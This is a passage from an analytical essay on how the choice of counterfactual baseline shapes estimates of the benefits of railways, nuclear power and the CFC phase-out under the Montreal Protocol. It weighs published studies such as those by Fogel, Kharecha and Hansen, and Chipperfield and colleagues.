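When distortions like this are common, the argument behind the ceiling fails. Fogel thought assuming a fixed quantity of freight exaggerated the loss, because without railways people would have shipped less. Hornbeck and Rotemberg point out that if the lost production was worth more than it cost, shipping less makes the loss larger.

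The economist Paul David had made a related objection in 1969. In some industries the cost per unit falls as output grows, so if railways open a larger market to them, every customer gains. David suggested that the benefits might be ten times Fogel's estimate. He gave no examples, which weakens the claim, but Leunig offers one. By 1897 the mail-order firm Sears had a 786-page catalogue, and it could keep its costs down only by shipping huge numbers of goods quickly and reliably, which canals would not have allowed. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that costs do not fall with scale, so the effect they describe is separate from David's, and both could be real.

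### Which canals would people have built?

Fogel's 2.7% estimate assumes no new canals. He thought Americans would have dug some without railways, so he used detailed terrain maps to plan 37 canals totaling 5,000 miles. Together with other adjustments, these canals reduced the estimated loss on farm goods to about 1.8% of output.

David noticed that this reduction implied a return of more than 50% a year on the money spent digging the canals. That looks too high, since investors rarely pass up such opportunities, but the canals would have earned that much only if the Midwest had been settled without railways. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), Fogel reported that doubling the construction costs would raise the loss only from 1.8% to 1.9%. This answers the objection that he had underestimated those costs, but doesn't address whether canals were a poor replacement for railways.

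Later estimates suggest that Fogel's proposed canals would have made up for less of the loss of the railways than he thought. He calculated that they would have recovered 30% of the loss on trips from farms to local markets. In their 2013 draft, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that the same canals would have recovered only 13% of the total loss, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg found 12%. The canals would have brought much of the Midwest within 40 miles of water, but by 1890 the average wagon trip from a farm to a railway was only 10 miles. Wagon transport cost 23 cents per ton for each mile, so longer trips to water would have been expensive. Donaldson and Hornbeck also estimated in 2013 that better country roads would have recovered about 20%.

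Fogel also had to guess what boat owners would have charged without railways. He assumed that rates would have stayed the same, though busier canals might have become cheaper to run. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad redux*, the economist Thomas Holmes objected that this assumed competition, when boat and dock owners might have raised their prices without trains to compete with. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated in a draft that higher water rates would have increased the loss by 22%.

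Swisher (2017), in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, asked which canals private firms would have found it profitable to build. In Swisher's computer model, a firm builds a link if the link's traffic will pay for it, ignoring any benefit to other firms. Without railways, firms built about six times as many canal links as in the real network of 1861, yet output was still 45% lower. Canals and railways helped each other in the model. Removing one reduced trade, which left the other with less traffic and gave firms less reason to build.

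The 45% figure is probably much too high, because the model treats transport as the only source of growth, and Swisher calls the figure an upper bound. When Swisher applied Fogel's own method to these canals, the loss came to less than 10%. The difference between the two results therefore comes mostly from how the loss is valued, and only partly from the choice of canals. The study is more useful as a warning that an analyst who designs the best possible substitute should also explain who would have paid for it.

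### What an analyst should report

The railway studies are hard to compare because each one changed the baseline and the method of valuation at the same time. It is more informative to keep the method fixed and change only the baseline, as Hornbeck and Rotemberg did in a series of calculations for 1890. All of these let the population fall until wages match their real level:

| Baseline | Loss of productivity |
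|---|---|
| No railways | 26.7% |
| No railways, but Fogel's extra canals | 23.5% |
| Only the railways that existed in 1850 | 22.3% |
| Only the railways that existed in 1860 | 15.6% |
| Only the railways that existed in 1870 | 9.9% |
| Only the railways that existed in 1880 | 2.6% |
| All the railways, but at double the freight rates | 8.7% |

Each row suits a particular purpose, which the analyst should state. The first two help answer Fogel's question of whether railways were indispensable. The rows for earlier networks help to judge whether the later construction was worthwhile, and they come closest to a baseline in which railways were invented later. The last row most resembles a change in regulation, since a government can raise or lower what railways charge. It also shows that railways would have been well worth having at twice the price.

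An analyst should report at least the most likely alternative and one plausible alternative on either side of it, with evidence for each. If the verdict is positive against all of them, readers can accept it without agreeing on the baseline. If it is positive against some and negative against others, readers need to know which assumption changed it. For the railways, every baseline in these studies gives a gain, but the studies count only economic output. They leave out deaths in railway accidents and the land Native Americans lost as the lines brought settlers west.

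The reasons for the other assumptions also belong beside the figures. For instance, an analyst could report that railways were worth about 8% of American output in 1890 compared with existing waterways and wagons, assuming the population would have been the same without railways. The analyst could then give a figure of 20% or more if far fewer immigrants would have come, and explain that this higher figure assumes farms were as inefficiently small as factories.

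## Nuclear power: what would have generated the electricity instead

Electricity is the same for the people who use it whatever generates it, so most of the benefit of nuclear power comes from avoiding the harm that another kind of power station would have done. Coal smoke contains fine particles that cause heart and lung disease far downwind. Gas burns much more cleanly, and wind turbines emit nothing while they run. An analyst therefore has to decide which of these nuclear power replaced before estimating how many lives it saved.

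### Where the figure of 1.84 million comes from

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They chose a substitute for each of 441 reactors based on its capacity factor, which is its actual output as a share of what it would produce running nonstop at full power. They assumed that coal plants would have replaced reactors with a capacity factor above 65%, and gas plants the rest. Worldwide, this rule gives a mix of about 95% coal and 5% gas.

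They then multiplied each country's nuclear output by the number of deaths that each source causes per terawatt-hour. A terawatt-hour is what a one-gigawatt reactor generates in about six weeks at full power. The figures were 28.67 deaths for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power. They came from an earlier study of Europe, and cover accidents and pollution at every stage from mining to waste disposal. Finally, Kharecha and Hansen subtracted the deaths that nuclear power itself caused:

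Deaths prevented = output × (coal share × 28.67 + gas share × 2.82 − 0.074)

Nuclear power caused 4,900 deaths. Dividing that by 0.074 deaths per terawatt-hour gives a total output of about 66,000 terawatt-hours. With this output and the worldwide mix, the formula gives 1.8 million deaths prevented, close to the total Kharecha and Hansen published, which they reached by adding up estimates for each country.

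The death rates for coal and gas are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for coal runs from 7.15 to 114 deaths per terawatt-hour, or from about a quarter of the central figure to four times it, and the interval for gas is proportionally as wide. The total could therefore be as low as 460,000 or as high as 7 million. Even the low figure is more than ninety times the 4,900 deaths attributed to nuclear power.

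Kharecha and Hansen also used the same death rates for every country and year. Some Chinese coal plants cause an estimated 77 deaths per terawatt-hour, so the true total may be higher. The calculation leaves out deaths from climate change. It also leaves out serious illnesses, which outnumber deaths by about ten to one for fossil fuels and three to one for nuclear power.

### One terawatt-hour under different baselines

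The same death rates, along with Kharecha and Hansen's emission rates for greenhouse gases, show how much depends on the substitute. For one terawatt-hour of nuclear electricity, the sums come out as follows:

| What replaces the reactor | Deaths avoided | Greenhouse gases avoided (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% coal, 5% gas | 27.3 | 960,000 |
| Two-thirds coal, one-third gas | 20.0 | 830,000 |
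| All gas | 2.7 | 540,000 |
| Low-carbon sources or saved energy | About 0 | About 0 |

The second row uses the world's mix of coal and gas power from 2000 to 2009. In the last row, nuclear power does slightly worse than saving energy, which causes no deaths.

If gas had been the only substitute, nuclear power would have prevented about 180,000 deaths from 1971 to 2009, a tenth of the published figure, but its climate benefit would have fallen by less than half. Whether nuclear power replaced coal or gas should therefore matter more to someone who values it mainly for clean air than to someone who values it mainly for the climate.

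Kharecha and Hansen give good reasons for assuming that coal would have replaced nuclear power. Coal plants resemble reactors in size, cost and hours of operation. Power companies built most of their reactors before 1990, and the efficient gas plants that could have done the same job only became available in the early 1990s. Wind and solar power were not realistic substitutes on that scale either. Even in the 2000s, all renewables other than hydropower supplied only 2% of the world's electricity.

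This makes coal the most likely main substitute, but 95% may still be too high. Many countries burned oil for electricity in the 1970s, which the calculation ignores. People might also have used less electricity if it had cost more. Kharecha and Hansen consider the baseline a smaller source of uncertainty than the death rates. That is true only if gas was an unlikely substitute, because assuming gas instead of coal changes the answer tenfold, while the uncertainty in the death rates changes it fourfold.

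### The published objections

Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013) objected in *Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* that energy efficiency and renewables had more potential in the near term, that nuclear power saves lives only at high cost and with a greater risk of spreading nuclear weapons, that it does not suit developing countries, and that the estimates of cancer from radiation were flawed.

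Their case rested partly on delay. Mark Jacobson, a co-author, had calculated that a reactor takes 10 to 19 years from planning to operation. Fossil fuel plants keep running in the meantime, and he counted their emissions against nuclear power. In *Response to Dr. Jim Hansen’s Comments Posted on December 29, 2015*, he again described nuclear power as an opportunity cost, meaning that the money and time spent on reactors could have produced more clean electricity if spent elsewhere.

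In *Response to Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen objected that the delays Jacobson cited reflected only American experience. In France, nuclear output grew about fifteenfold between 1977 and 1987, and its share of the country's electricity rose from 8.5% to over 70%. They also argued that wind and solar power vary too much to replace coal plants, which can run continuously.

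The opportunity cost of a reactor depends on when someone decides to build it. In 1975, a government that turned one down could have insulated houses, but it could not have bought wind farms with a similar output. By 2013 the alternatives were much better. According to *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn*, renewables supplied 55.8% of Germany's net power generation in the first half of 2020, although the pandemic had reduced demand. The objection is therefore much stronger against Kharecha and Hansen's forecast than against their historical estimate. They forecast that nuclear power would prevent between 420,000 and 7.04 million further deaths by 2050, but called this an upper limit because renewables might replace much of the nuclear power that countries chose not to build.

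### What replaced reactors that closed

When reactors close unexpectedly, researchers can observe what replaces them instead of assuming it. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company in the American South, shut down both its nuclear plants. Regulators had become stricter after the Three Mile Island accident. The Browns Ferry plant closed in March after a long series of violations, and Sequoyah closed in August after a review warned that its operators might not be able to shut the reactors down safely in an accident.

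Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, found that for each megawatt-hour the reactors would have generated, the company's coal plants generated about one more. He then compared births in counties whose coal plants had increased their output with those in counties whose plants had hardly changed, over the eighteen months before and after the shutdown. In the worst-affected counties, airborne particle concentrations rose from the 40s to the 50s, in micrograms per cubic metre. That was still below the legal limit of 75, but babies there weighed about 134 grams less at birth.

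Kharecha and Hansen's estimate leaves out harm of this kind. Severnini's result also suggests that a fixed number of deaths per terawatt-hour is too simple. Particle levels rose by a similar amount in another group of counties, from the 30s to the 40s, without a statistically significant effect on birth weight. If there is a threshold near 50 micrograms, the harm from burning more coal depends on how dirty the air already is. The evidence for a threshold is only suggestive, though, because a study of one region's coal plants could easily miss a small effect.

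The case for a coal baseline is very strong for Tennessee in 1985, because a drought had limited hydropower and left the power company with few other options. But a company that suddenly shuts down its reactors runs its existing plants harder, whereas one that had never built them would have had years to build something else. In the Tennessee Valley that would probably have been more coal plants, but it could be different elsewhere.

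### Germany, Japan and the United States

Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution killed more people. A 2019 draft of the paper had put the cost at $12 billion a year.

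*Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) describes how Jarvis and colleagues estimated what would have happened without Germany's nuclear phase-out. They used data from 2010 to 2019 to train a computer model that predicts how much electricity each German power station generates in each hour, given demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewables and the limits of the grid. They ran the model once with the closures and once with the reactors still open. Comparing the two runs, they found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the nuclear output. They concluded that the phase-out could look worthwhile only to policymakers who greatly exaggerated how likely or how costly a nuclear accident would be.

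*German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues instead that closing the reactors led Germany to invest more in renewables, which made them cheaper around the world, and that the phase-out therefore did not increase carbon emissions overall.

Suppose Germany closes reactors that generate 100 terawatt-hours a year and builds wind farms that generate the same amount. If it builds the wind farms because it closes the reactors, the closure does not increase its use of coal. But if it would have built them anyway, it could have kept the reactors and generated 100 terawatt-hours a year less from coal.

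Deschenes reports that coal and imports replaced most of the lost output, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. This is good evidence about pollution in Germany during those years, but it does not show how far the closures reduced the price of solar panels elsewhere. That effect is hard to measure because Germany was already subsidising renewables before 2011.

*External costs of electricity generation in 27 European countries from 2010–2030* finds that Germany can reduce the total harm from its electricity while giving up nuclear power, because it is replacing the lost capacity largely with renewables. But the harm might have fallen faster with the reactors running, so a fall over time does not by itself show that giving up nuclear power reduced it.

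Some recent estimates also assume this substitution. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, attributes 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the phase-out by March 2026. At Kharecha and Hansen's emission rate for coal, that much carbon dioxide corresponds to about 900 terawatt-hours, so the estimate implies roughly 26 deaths per terawatt-hour. This is close to Kharecha and Hansen's death rate for coal but should not count as independent confirmation of it.

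Other grids would respond differently. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study* describes an MIT simulation in which closing every American reactor causes 5,200 more pollution deaths in a year. American reactors generate roughly 800 terawatt-hours a year, so that is about 6.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, between the figures for gas and coal. When a large American nuclear plant closed in 2012, gas plants in the same state replaced its output.

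In Japan, nuclear output fell by 63% in the fiscal year after Fukushima, while generation from fossil fuels rose by 26%. Households and businesses also used less electricity. The harm from saving energy depends on how people do it, though the last row of the table assumes there is none. Better insulation does no harm, but higher prices might lead some elderly people to leave the heating off in winter. Deschenes found that the German closures also raised wholesale electricity prices, so a complete account must include what people gave up because of the cost.

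### The plants that nobody built after Chernobyl

Countries also built fewer reactors than they might otherwise have. In a preliminary draft of *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl has caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide.

They first estimated how much more slowly the number of nuclear plants grew in democracies after 1986. Over 38 years, the slowdown added up to 389 fewer plants across 34 countries. They then used satellite measurements to see how air quality changed in the nearest city when a new plant opened. From the improvement, they calculated that each plant would save 816,058 years of life, and multiplied this by 389.

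Both numbers look too high. The world has only about 440 reactors, so reaching the baseline would have required the building boom to continue for decades despite rising costs. The baseline implies 173 more plants in the United States alone.

Kharecha and Hansen's method gives a much lower figure for each plant. A one-gigawatt reactor with a capacity factor of 80% would generate about 266 terawatt-hours in 38 years. If coal would otherwise have generated almost all of that electricity, the reactor would prevent about 7,300 deaths, or 73,000 lost years of life if each victim lost ten years. Makarin and colleagues' figure is eleven times as high. Some plants have several reactors, which might explain part of the gap.

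The satellite data also start only in 2001, so the study applies recent changes in air quality to the whole period since 1986. Makarin and colleagues warn that their estimate "should not be interpreted literally", but it supports the more modest conclusion that the slowdown probably made the air dirtier. They also found that democracies kept older reactors running longer and that older reactors have more accidents, so building fewer plants did not necessarily make the remaining ones safer.

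### How many people did the accidents kill?

Kharecha and Hansen calculated their figure of 4,900 deaths by multiplying nuclear output by a fixed death rate, not by counting known victims. This method assigns 1,500 deaths to the United States and only 460 to the former Soviet Union, where Chernobyl happened.

Counts of confirmed deaths are much lower. Kharecha and Hansen cite a United Nations scientific committee that attributed 43 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl as of 2006. The dead were 28 plant workers and emergency responders and 15 of the roughly 6,000 people who had developed thyroid cancer. Researchers have not conclusively attributed any deaths to radiation from Three Mile Island. In 2018, the Japanese government acknowledged that a worker at Fukushima had died from radiation exposure.

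People disagree about how many additional deaths small doses of radiation caused. Most estimates use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses. Suppose an accident gives 100 million people one millisievert of radiation each, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. If the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, the model predicts 5,000 deaths. A model that assumes doses below 100 millisieverts are harmless would predict none.

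Sovacool and colleagues accused Kharecha and Hansen of not using the linear model. Kharecha and Hansen replied that the 4,900 figure is based on it. But they doubt that the model holds at low doses and think the figure could be about a hundred times too high, partly because nobody has found evidence of large numbers of deaths from past accidents.

That is weak evidence against the linear model. In the example, around 20 million of the 100 million people would die of cancer anyway. Researchers could not detect another 5,000 deaths spread over several decades. The evidence does rule out a very large toll among the people who received the highest doses.

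Evacuations can also kill. Estimates attribute about 2,200 deaths to the evacuation after Fukushima, many of them among elderly or chronically ill people who had to leave hospitals and care homes. Anyone judging nuclear power should count the deaths of people who had to move because of the reactors rather than the tsunami. To judge the decision to evacuate, we would also need to know how much radiation people would have received if they had stayed.

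Uncertainty about low doses matters much less if the substitute is coal. WePlanet DACH's *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026) allows for 50 to 5,000 deaths from the accident, and calculates that a coal plant in Chernobyl's place would have killed at least 28,728 more people than the accident did. That comparison overstates nuclear power's advantage because it assumes the site would have generated 1,377 terawatt-hours over its lifetime. Chernobyl's four one-gigawatt reactors could have generated at most about 800 between 1977, when the first started, and 2000, when the last closed.

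Even if Chernobyl caused 50,000 deaths, nuclear power as a whole would still be far better than coal and probably better than gas. Compared with wind power or saved energy, though, those deaths would make the verdict clearly negative.

### Costs that are not deaths

A count of deaths also leaves out financial costs and disruption. Makarin and colleagues report that the emergency response and clean-up at Chernobyl involved more than 500,000 people and cost an estimated $68 billion. In 1991, Belarus spent 22% of its national budget on dealing with the consequences. The British government restricted sales from nearly 10,000 farms because radioactive rain had fallen on their land, and some restrictions lasted until 2012.

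Construction is expensive even when nothing goes wrong with the reactor. The estimated cost of two new reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction. Companies around the world have abandoned 90 unfinished reactors since the 1980s. Recent Chinese reactors have taken four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each, so high costs are not inevitable. Weibezahn, Steigerwald and colleagues (2026) note that financing arrangements increasingly shift the risks of construction and revenue to taxpayers or electricity customers. An assessment based only on the power company's accounts could miss those costs.

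Whether the extra money is worth spending also depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear electricity costs $20 more per megawatt-hour than the alternative, or $20 million more per terawatt-hour (a million megawatt-hours). If nuclear power replaces Kharecha and Hansen's mix of coal and gas, each terawatt-hour prevents 27.3 deaths, at about $730,000 each. If it replaces only gas, each prevented death costs about $7.3 million. An analyst who valued preventing a death at $5 million would accept the first price but not the second.

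Including climate damage could reverse the result for gas. Nuclear power emits 540,000 fewer tonnes of greenhouse gases per terawatt-hour than gas does. If each tonne does $50 of damage, avoiding those emissions is worth $27 million, which is more than the extra cost of $20 million. Compared with a low-carbon substitute at the lower price, nuclear power would have almost no health or climate benefit to offset that cost.

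Radioactive waste is harder to include. The death rates cover waste disposal, but they do not include the cost of storing spent fuel safely for thousands of years. The present value of that cost depends heavily on the discount rate, and choosing a rate does not settle whether the people who will have to look after the waste would have agreed to do so.

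## CFCs: simulating a world that was avoided

The case for CFCs, like the case for nuclear power, rests largely on what they replaced. A refrigerator cools food by evaporating a fluid inside the cabinet and condensing it again outside. In the 1920s the fluid was usually ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and the pipes sometimes leaked. Methyl chloride was especially dangerous because it is poisonous and has little smell. Doctors in Chicago linked ten deaths in 1928 and 1929 to methyl chloride leaks. A leak of CFC-12, the main new refrigerant, would not have harmed a sleeping family.

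### How much of the benefit needed CFCs

Home refrigerators were already spreading when CFCs arrived. General Electric launched a model in 1927 that sealed its sulphur dioxide refrigerant in a steel unit, which made leaks much rarer. It sold more than a million. Many new refrigerators today use isobutane, which is flammable but safe in the small amounts they need. Chemists knew about isobutane in 1930, but the compressors of the time would have needed more of it and leaked more. So CFCs probably made refrigerators safer and got them into some homes sooner.

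Air conditioning has saved many lives. Barreca and colleagues (2016) found that the effect of very hot days on American death rates fell by about 75% during the twentieth century, and that home air conditioning explained almost all of the fall. But most home air conditioners used HCFC-22, a related chemical that does about a twentieth as much damage to ozone per kilogram as CFCs. CFCs mainly cooled cars and large buildings, so crediting them with every life that air conditioning saved would greatly overstate their benefit. However, HCFC-22 came out of the same line of research, so it might have arrived later without CFCs.

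CFCs were hardest to replace in asthma inhalers. The pressurised inhaler, introduced in 1956, needed a propellant that patients could safely breathe, and manufacturers did not sell a version without CFCs until the mid-1990s. But inhalers used a tiny share of the world's CFCs. Spray cans used far more, and for most of them a pump or another gas would have worked.

### From emissions to ozone

To estimate the harm that the Montreal Protocol prevented, researchers simulate the atmosphere with and without the treaty. They call the simulation without it the "world avoided".

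Modelers first have to assume how much CFC and other ozone-depleting gas people would have released. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, assumed that production would have grown by 3% a year. Production had grown several times faster before 1974, but even at 3% it would have doubled about every 23 years and risen tenfold between 1987 and 2065.

A computer model then calculates the effects of those gases. CFCs last for decades, long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Newman and colleagues used a model that also calculates how ozone loss changes temperatures and winds. In their simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065.

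The simulated loss is abrupt in the lower stratosphere over the tropics, where ozone holds steady until about 2053 and then falls almost to zero within five years. More air has been rising there, cooling the region until the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole can begin. A straight-line projection of the tropical trend from 2050 would have missed the collapse.

Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, asked what the treaty had achieved by 2013. They also assumed 3% growth from 1987, but they used each year's real weather instead of weather generated by the model. This let them compare the model's results for particular years with satellite measurements.

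| | With the treaty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest ozone over the Arctic, March 2011 | About 230 Dobson units | Below 120 |
| Largest area of the Antarctic ozone hole, 2013 | About 26 million km² | Over 37 million km² |
| Ozone loss over northern middle latitudes, 2013 | About 4% | About 15% |

Scientists define an ozone hole as an area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone, where 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. By that definition, the Arctic narrowly avoided a hole in 2011. In the model without the treaty, it had one that year almost as large as those over Antarctica in the 1990s. The winter of 2010/11 was unusually cold, which favours ozone loss, but the model also produced smaller Arctic holes in many other years.

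The simulation with the treaty matched the satellite record to within a few Dobson units in most regions, which is good evidence that the model has the chemistry right at the chlorine levels that have actually occurred. Nobody can check the simulation without the treaty in the same way. Using real weather also leaves out the cooling that ozone loss causes in the Antarctic stratosphere, which deepens the hole, so Chipperfield and colleagues think they slightly underestimated the damage there.

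### From ozone to disease

With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that without the treaty, sunburning ultraviolet in 2011 would have been about 5% stronger in the tropics, 8% to 12% stronger in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and more than 14% stronger in northern Europe.

The last step uses a dose-response relation to estimate how many more skin cancers the extra ultraviolet would cause. If people spend as much time in the sun as before, 5% more sunburning ultraviolet eventually causes about 15% more squamous cell carcinomas and 8% more basal cell carcinomas, the two most common skin cancers. In the same proportions, a 14% increase in northern Europe would cause about 42% more squamous cell and 22% more basal cell carcinomas. These cancers would appear over several decades, because skin cancer develops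 long after exposure. The effect on melanoma, which is much more likely to kill, is less certain because nobody has measured which wavelengths cause it in humans.

Chipperfield and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2030 the treaty will be preventing about 2 million skin cancers a year, or 14% of the total, but they did not count cases themselves.

The largest published figures come from Madronich and colleagues (2021), who modeled everyone born in the United States between 1890 and 2100. They estimated that the treaty will prevent 443 million skin cancers, 63 million cataracts and 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer in this group. That is about one death for every 190 cancers, because doctors can remove most skin cancers before they spread. The group may include perhaps 700 million people, which would mean more than one prevented skin cancer for every two of them.

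Ultraviolet light also damages plants. Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, fed the ultraviolet levels from a world-avoided simulation into a model of vegetation. In the model, plants grew less and took up less carbon dioxide, so by the end of this century plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon. That would warm the planet by a further 0.5 to 1 °C. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and their direct effect would add about 1.7 °C. An estimate based only on skin cancer could therefore miss much of what the treaty achieved.

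### Where the method breaks down

Researchers learn how ultraviolet light affects cancer partly by comparing people who live under stronger and weaker sun. In the simulation by Newman and colleagues, the ultraviolet that causes sunburn more than doubles in northern summers by 2060. A doubling would give Britain roughly the summer sun of Brisbane, where many people have British ancestors and doctors know how much skin cancer to expect. If ultraviolet doubled in Brisbane, researchers would have no similar population living under equally strong sun to compare with.

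So the answer depends on how the analyst extends the rule. The analyst can add 3% more squamous cell cancers for each extra 1% of ultraviolet, or multiply the number of cancers by 1.15 for each successive 5% increase. For a 14% increase in ultraviolet, the two methods give similar answers, 42% and 46% more cancers. For a doubling, the first gives four times as many cancers and the second about seven times. Analysts can hardly distinguish between the methods using data from the world we live in.

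The calculations also assume that people would not change their behaviour. In fact many would buy hats and sunscreen or stay indoors at midday. Suppose ultraviolet rose by 20% and everyone spent a sixth less time outside. Their total exposure would be unchanged, so nobody would get an extra cancer. The calculations would therefore overstate the illness, but counting only actual cancers would leave out the time outdoors that people had lost.

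The assumption of endless growth is the hardest to believe. In the simulation, emissions keep growing even after a fifth, and then half, of the ozone layer is gone. Chipperfield and colleagues think it quite unlikely that emissions would have kept growing until the middle of this century without some policy response. The Arctic hole in their own simulation would probably have prompted one.

A more realistic baseline is a later treaty. If governments would otherwise have acted in 2000, the Montreal Protocol deserves credit for preventing the damage from thirteen more years of growth. That damage would still be large, because the gases stay in the air for decades, but much smaller than the loss of two thirds of the ozone layer. This baseline would greatly reduce the estimates that run to 2100. It would have less effect on the results for 2013, because growth could more plausibly have gone unchecked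 until then.

### What the phase-out cost

Even so, the treaty was almost certainly worth its cost. Consultants for the Canadian government estimated in *Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol* (1997) that replacing ozone-depleting substances would cost the world $235 billion between 1987 and 2060. They expected the replacement to prevent $459 billion of damage to fisheries, crops and materials, and did not put a dollar value on the health benefits.

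If we ignore the benefits to fish and crops and divide the whole $235 billion by the 2.3 million American deaths that Madronich and colleagues estimated would be prevented, each prevented death costs about $100,000. Even if their estimate is twenty times too high, the cost is about $2 million, well below what US agencies are willing to spend to prevent a death. Many of those deaths lie far in the future, so discounting would raise the cost, but the calculation also leaves out everyone outside the United States.

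Before the treaty took effect, the US Environmental Protection Agency forecast that it would cost the United States $21 billion and bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion. Sunstein (2007) quotes this forecast in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* and points out that the country would have gained even by acting alone, with benefits of about $1.4 trillion. American support for the treaty therefore did not depend on trusting other countries to comply.

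Some people did lose out. The United States banned the usual CFC asthma inhalers at the end of 2008, which took cheap generic versions off the market. Jena and colleagues (2015) found that insured patients' average payment per prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban. Since inhalers released so little CFC, these patients paid more for a very small benefit to the ozone layer.

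Governments still spend money under the treaty, but little of it on CFCs. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries comply, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The money is for phasing out HCFCs and reducing HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. An analyst should count this spending as a cost of dealing with the substitutes.

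### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The executive summary of the 2026 edition is already out, and the full report will follow at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The dates people usually quote for recovery, meaning a return to 1980 ozone levels, come from the 2022 edition. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives them as about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic.

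The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence of whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, NOAA (2026), the US ocean and weather agency, reported the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of wind around Antarctica had trapped cold air over a wider area. In the same announcement, Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 million to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting gases had stayed at their peak level of 2000. The estimated benefit would be larger if the baseline assumed that the gases had kept growing.

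The ozone layer may recover more slowly because the treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Governments had assumed that only 0.5% of these feedstocks would escape into the air, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the study found the real share is about 3.6%, and that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

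### The value of the ban and the value of CFCs

World-avoided studies estimate the value of the ban, but judging CFCs themselves requires comparing the actual world with one where nobody made them. Suppose we score each world by how well people's lives go, giving 100 to a world that never had CFCs and 20 to one with unlimited CFCs. If the actual world scores 98, the ban was worth 78 points, but CFCs did slightly more harm than good. If it scores 103, the ban was worth 83 points, and CFCs did more good than harm. The 443 million cancers are damage that CFCs could have done, so it would be odd to count preventing them as a benefit of the technology.

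The harm CFCs actually did is much smaller, but not zero. Ozone over the northern middle latitudes was 6% to 8% below its earlier average in the mid-1990s, when dust from a volcanic eruption made the loss worse, and still about 4% below in the mid-2010s. In the tropical results above, a 5% loss of ozone increased ultraviolet by about 5%. If the middle latitudes respond similarly, a lasting 4% loss would eventually cause about 12% more squamous cell cancers and 6% more basal cell cancers. The extra cancers would be hard to find in medical records, because tanning and holidays in the sun became more popular over the same decades.

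### Three verdicts on CFCs

CFC use before Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning probably did more good than harm, compared with the refrigerants available at the time. The Antarctic ozone hole first became detectable at the chlorine level reached around 1980. If production had stopped in 1974, chlorine might never have reached that level, although old refrigerators and foam would have kept leaking. The benefit was probably modest too, since sealed machines were already making the older gases safer. To be more confident, we would need a simulation in which production stops in 1974, and an estimate of how much more people would have paid for a CFC refrigerator than for a sealed sulphur dioxide one. Luck also played a part because, as the chemist Paul Crutzen remarked, similar compounds made with bromine would have been far more destructive.

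The right comparison for CFC use after the warning is an earlier phase-out, and each use needs to be judged separately. Spray cans did more harm than good, because they had cheap substitutes. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but many other countries kept using them. Inhalers were clearly worth having. For refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam, the answer depends on how quickly chemists could have found substitutes. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, began looking for them in the 1970s but stopped around 1980. If it could have had them ready ten years earlier than it did, much of this later use probably also did more harm than good.

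Some of the people who waited for more evidence were being reasonable. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the eventual loss of ozone would be about 16%. It lowered the estimate to 5% to 9% in 1982 and to 2% to 4% in 1984. A regulator who followed the science closely could have become less worried with each report, until British scientists reported the Antarctic hole in 1985.

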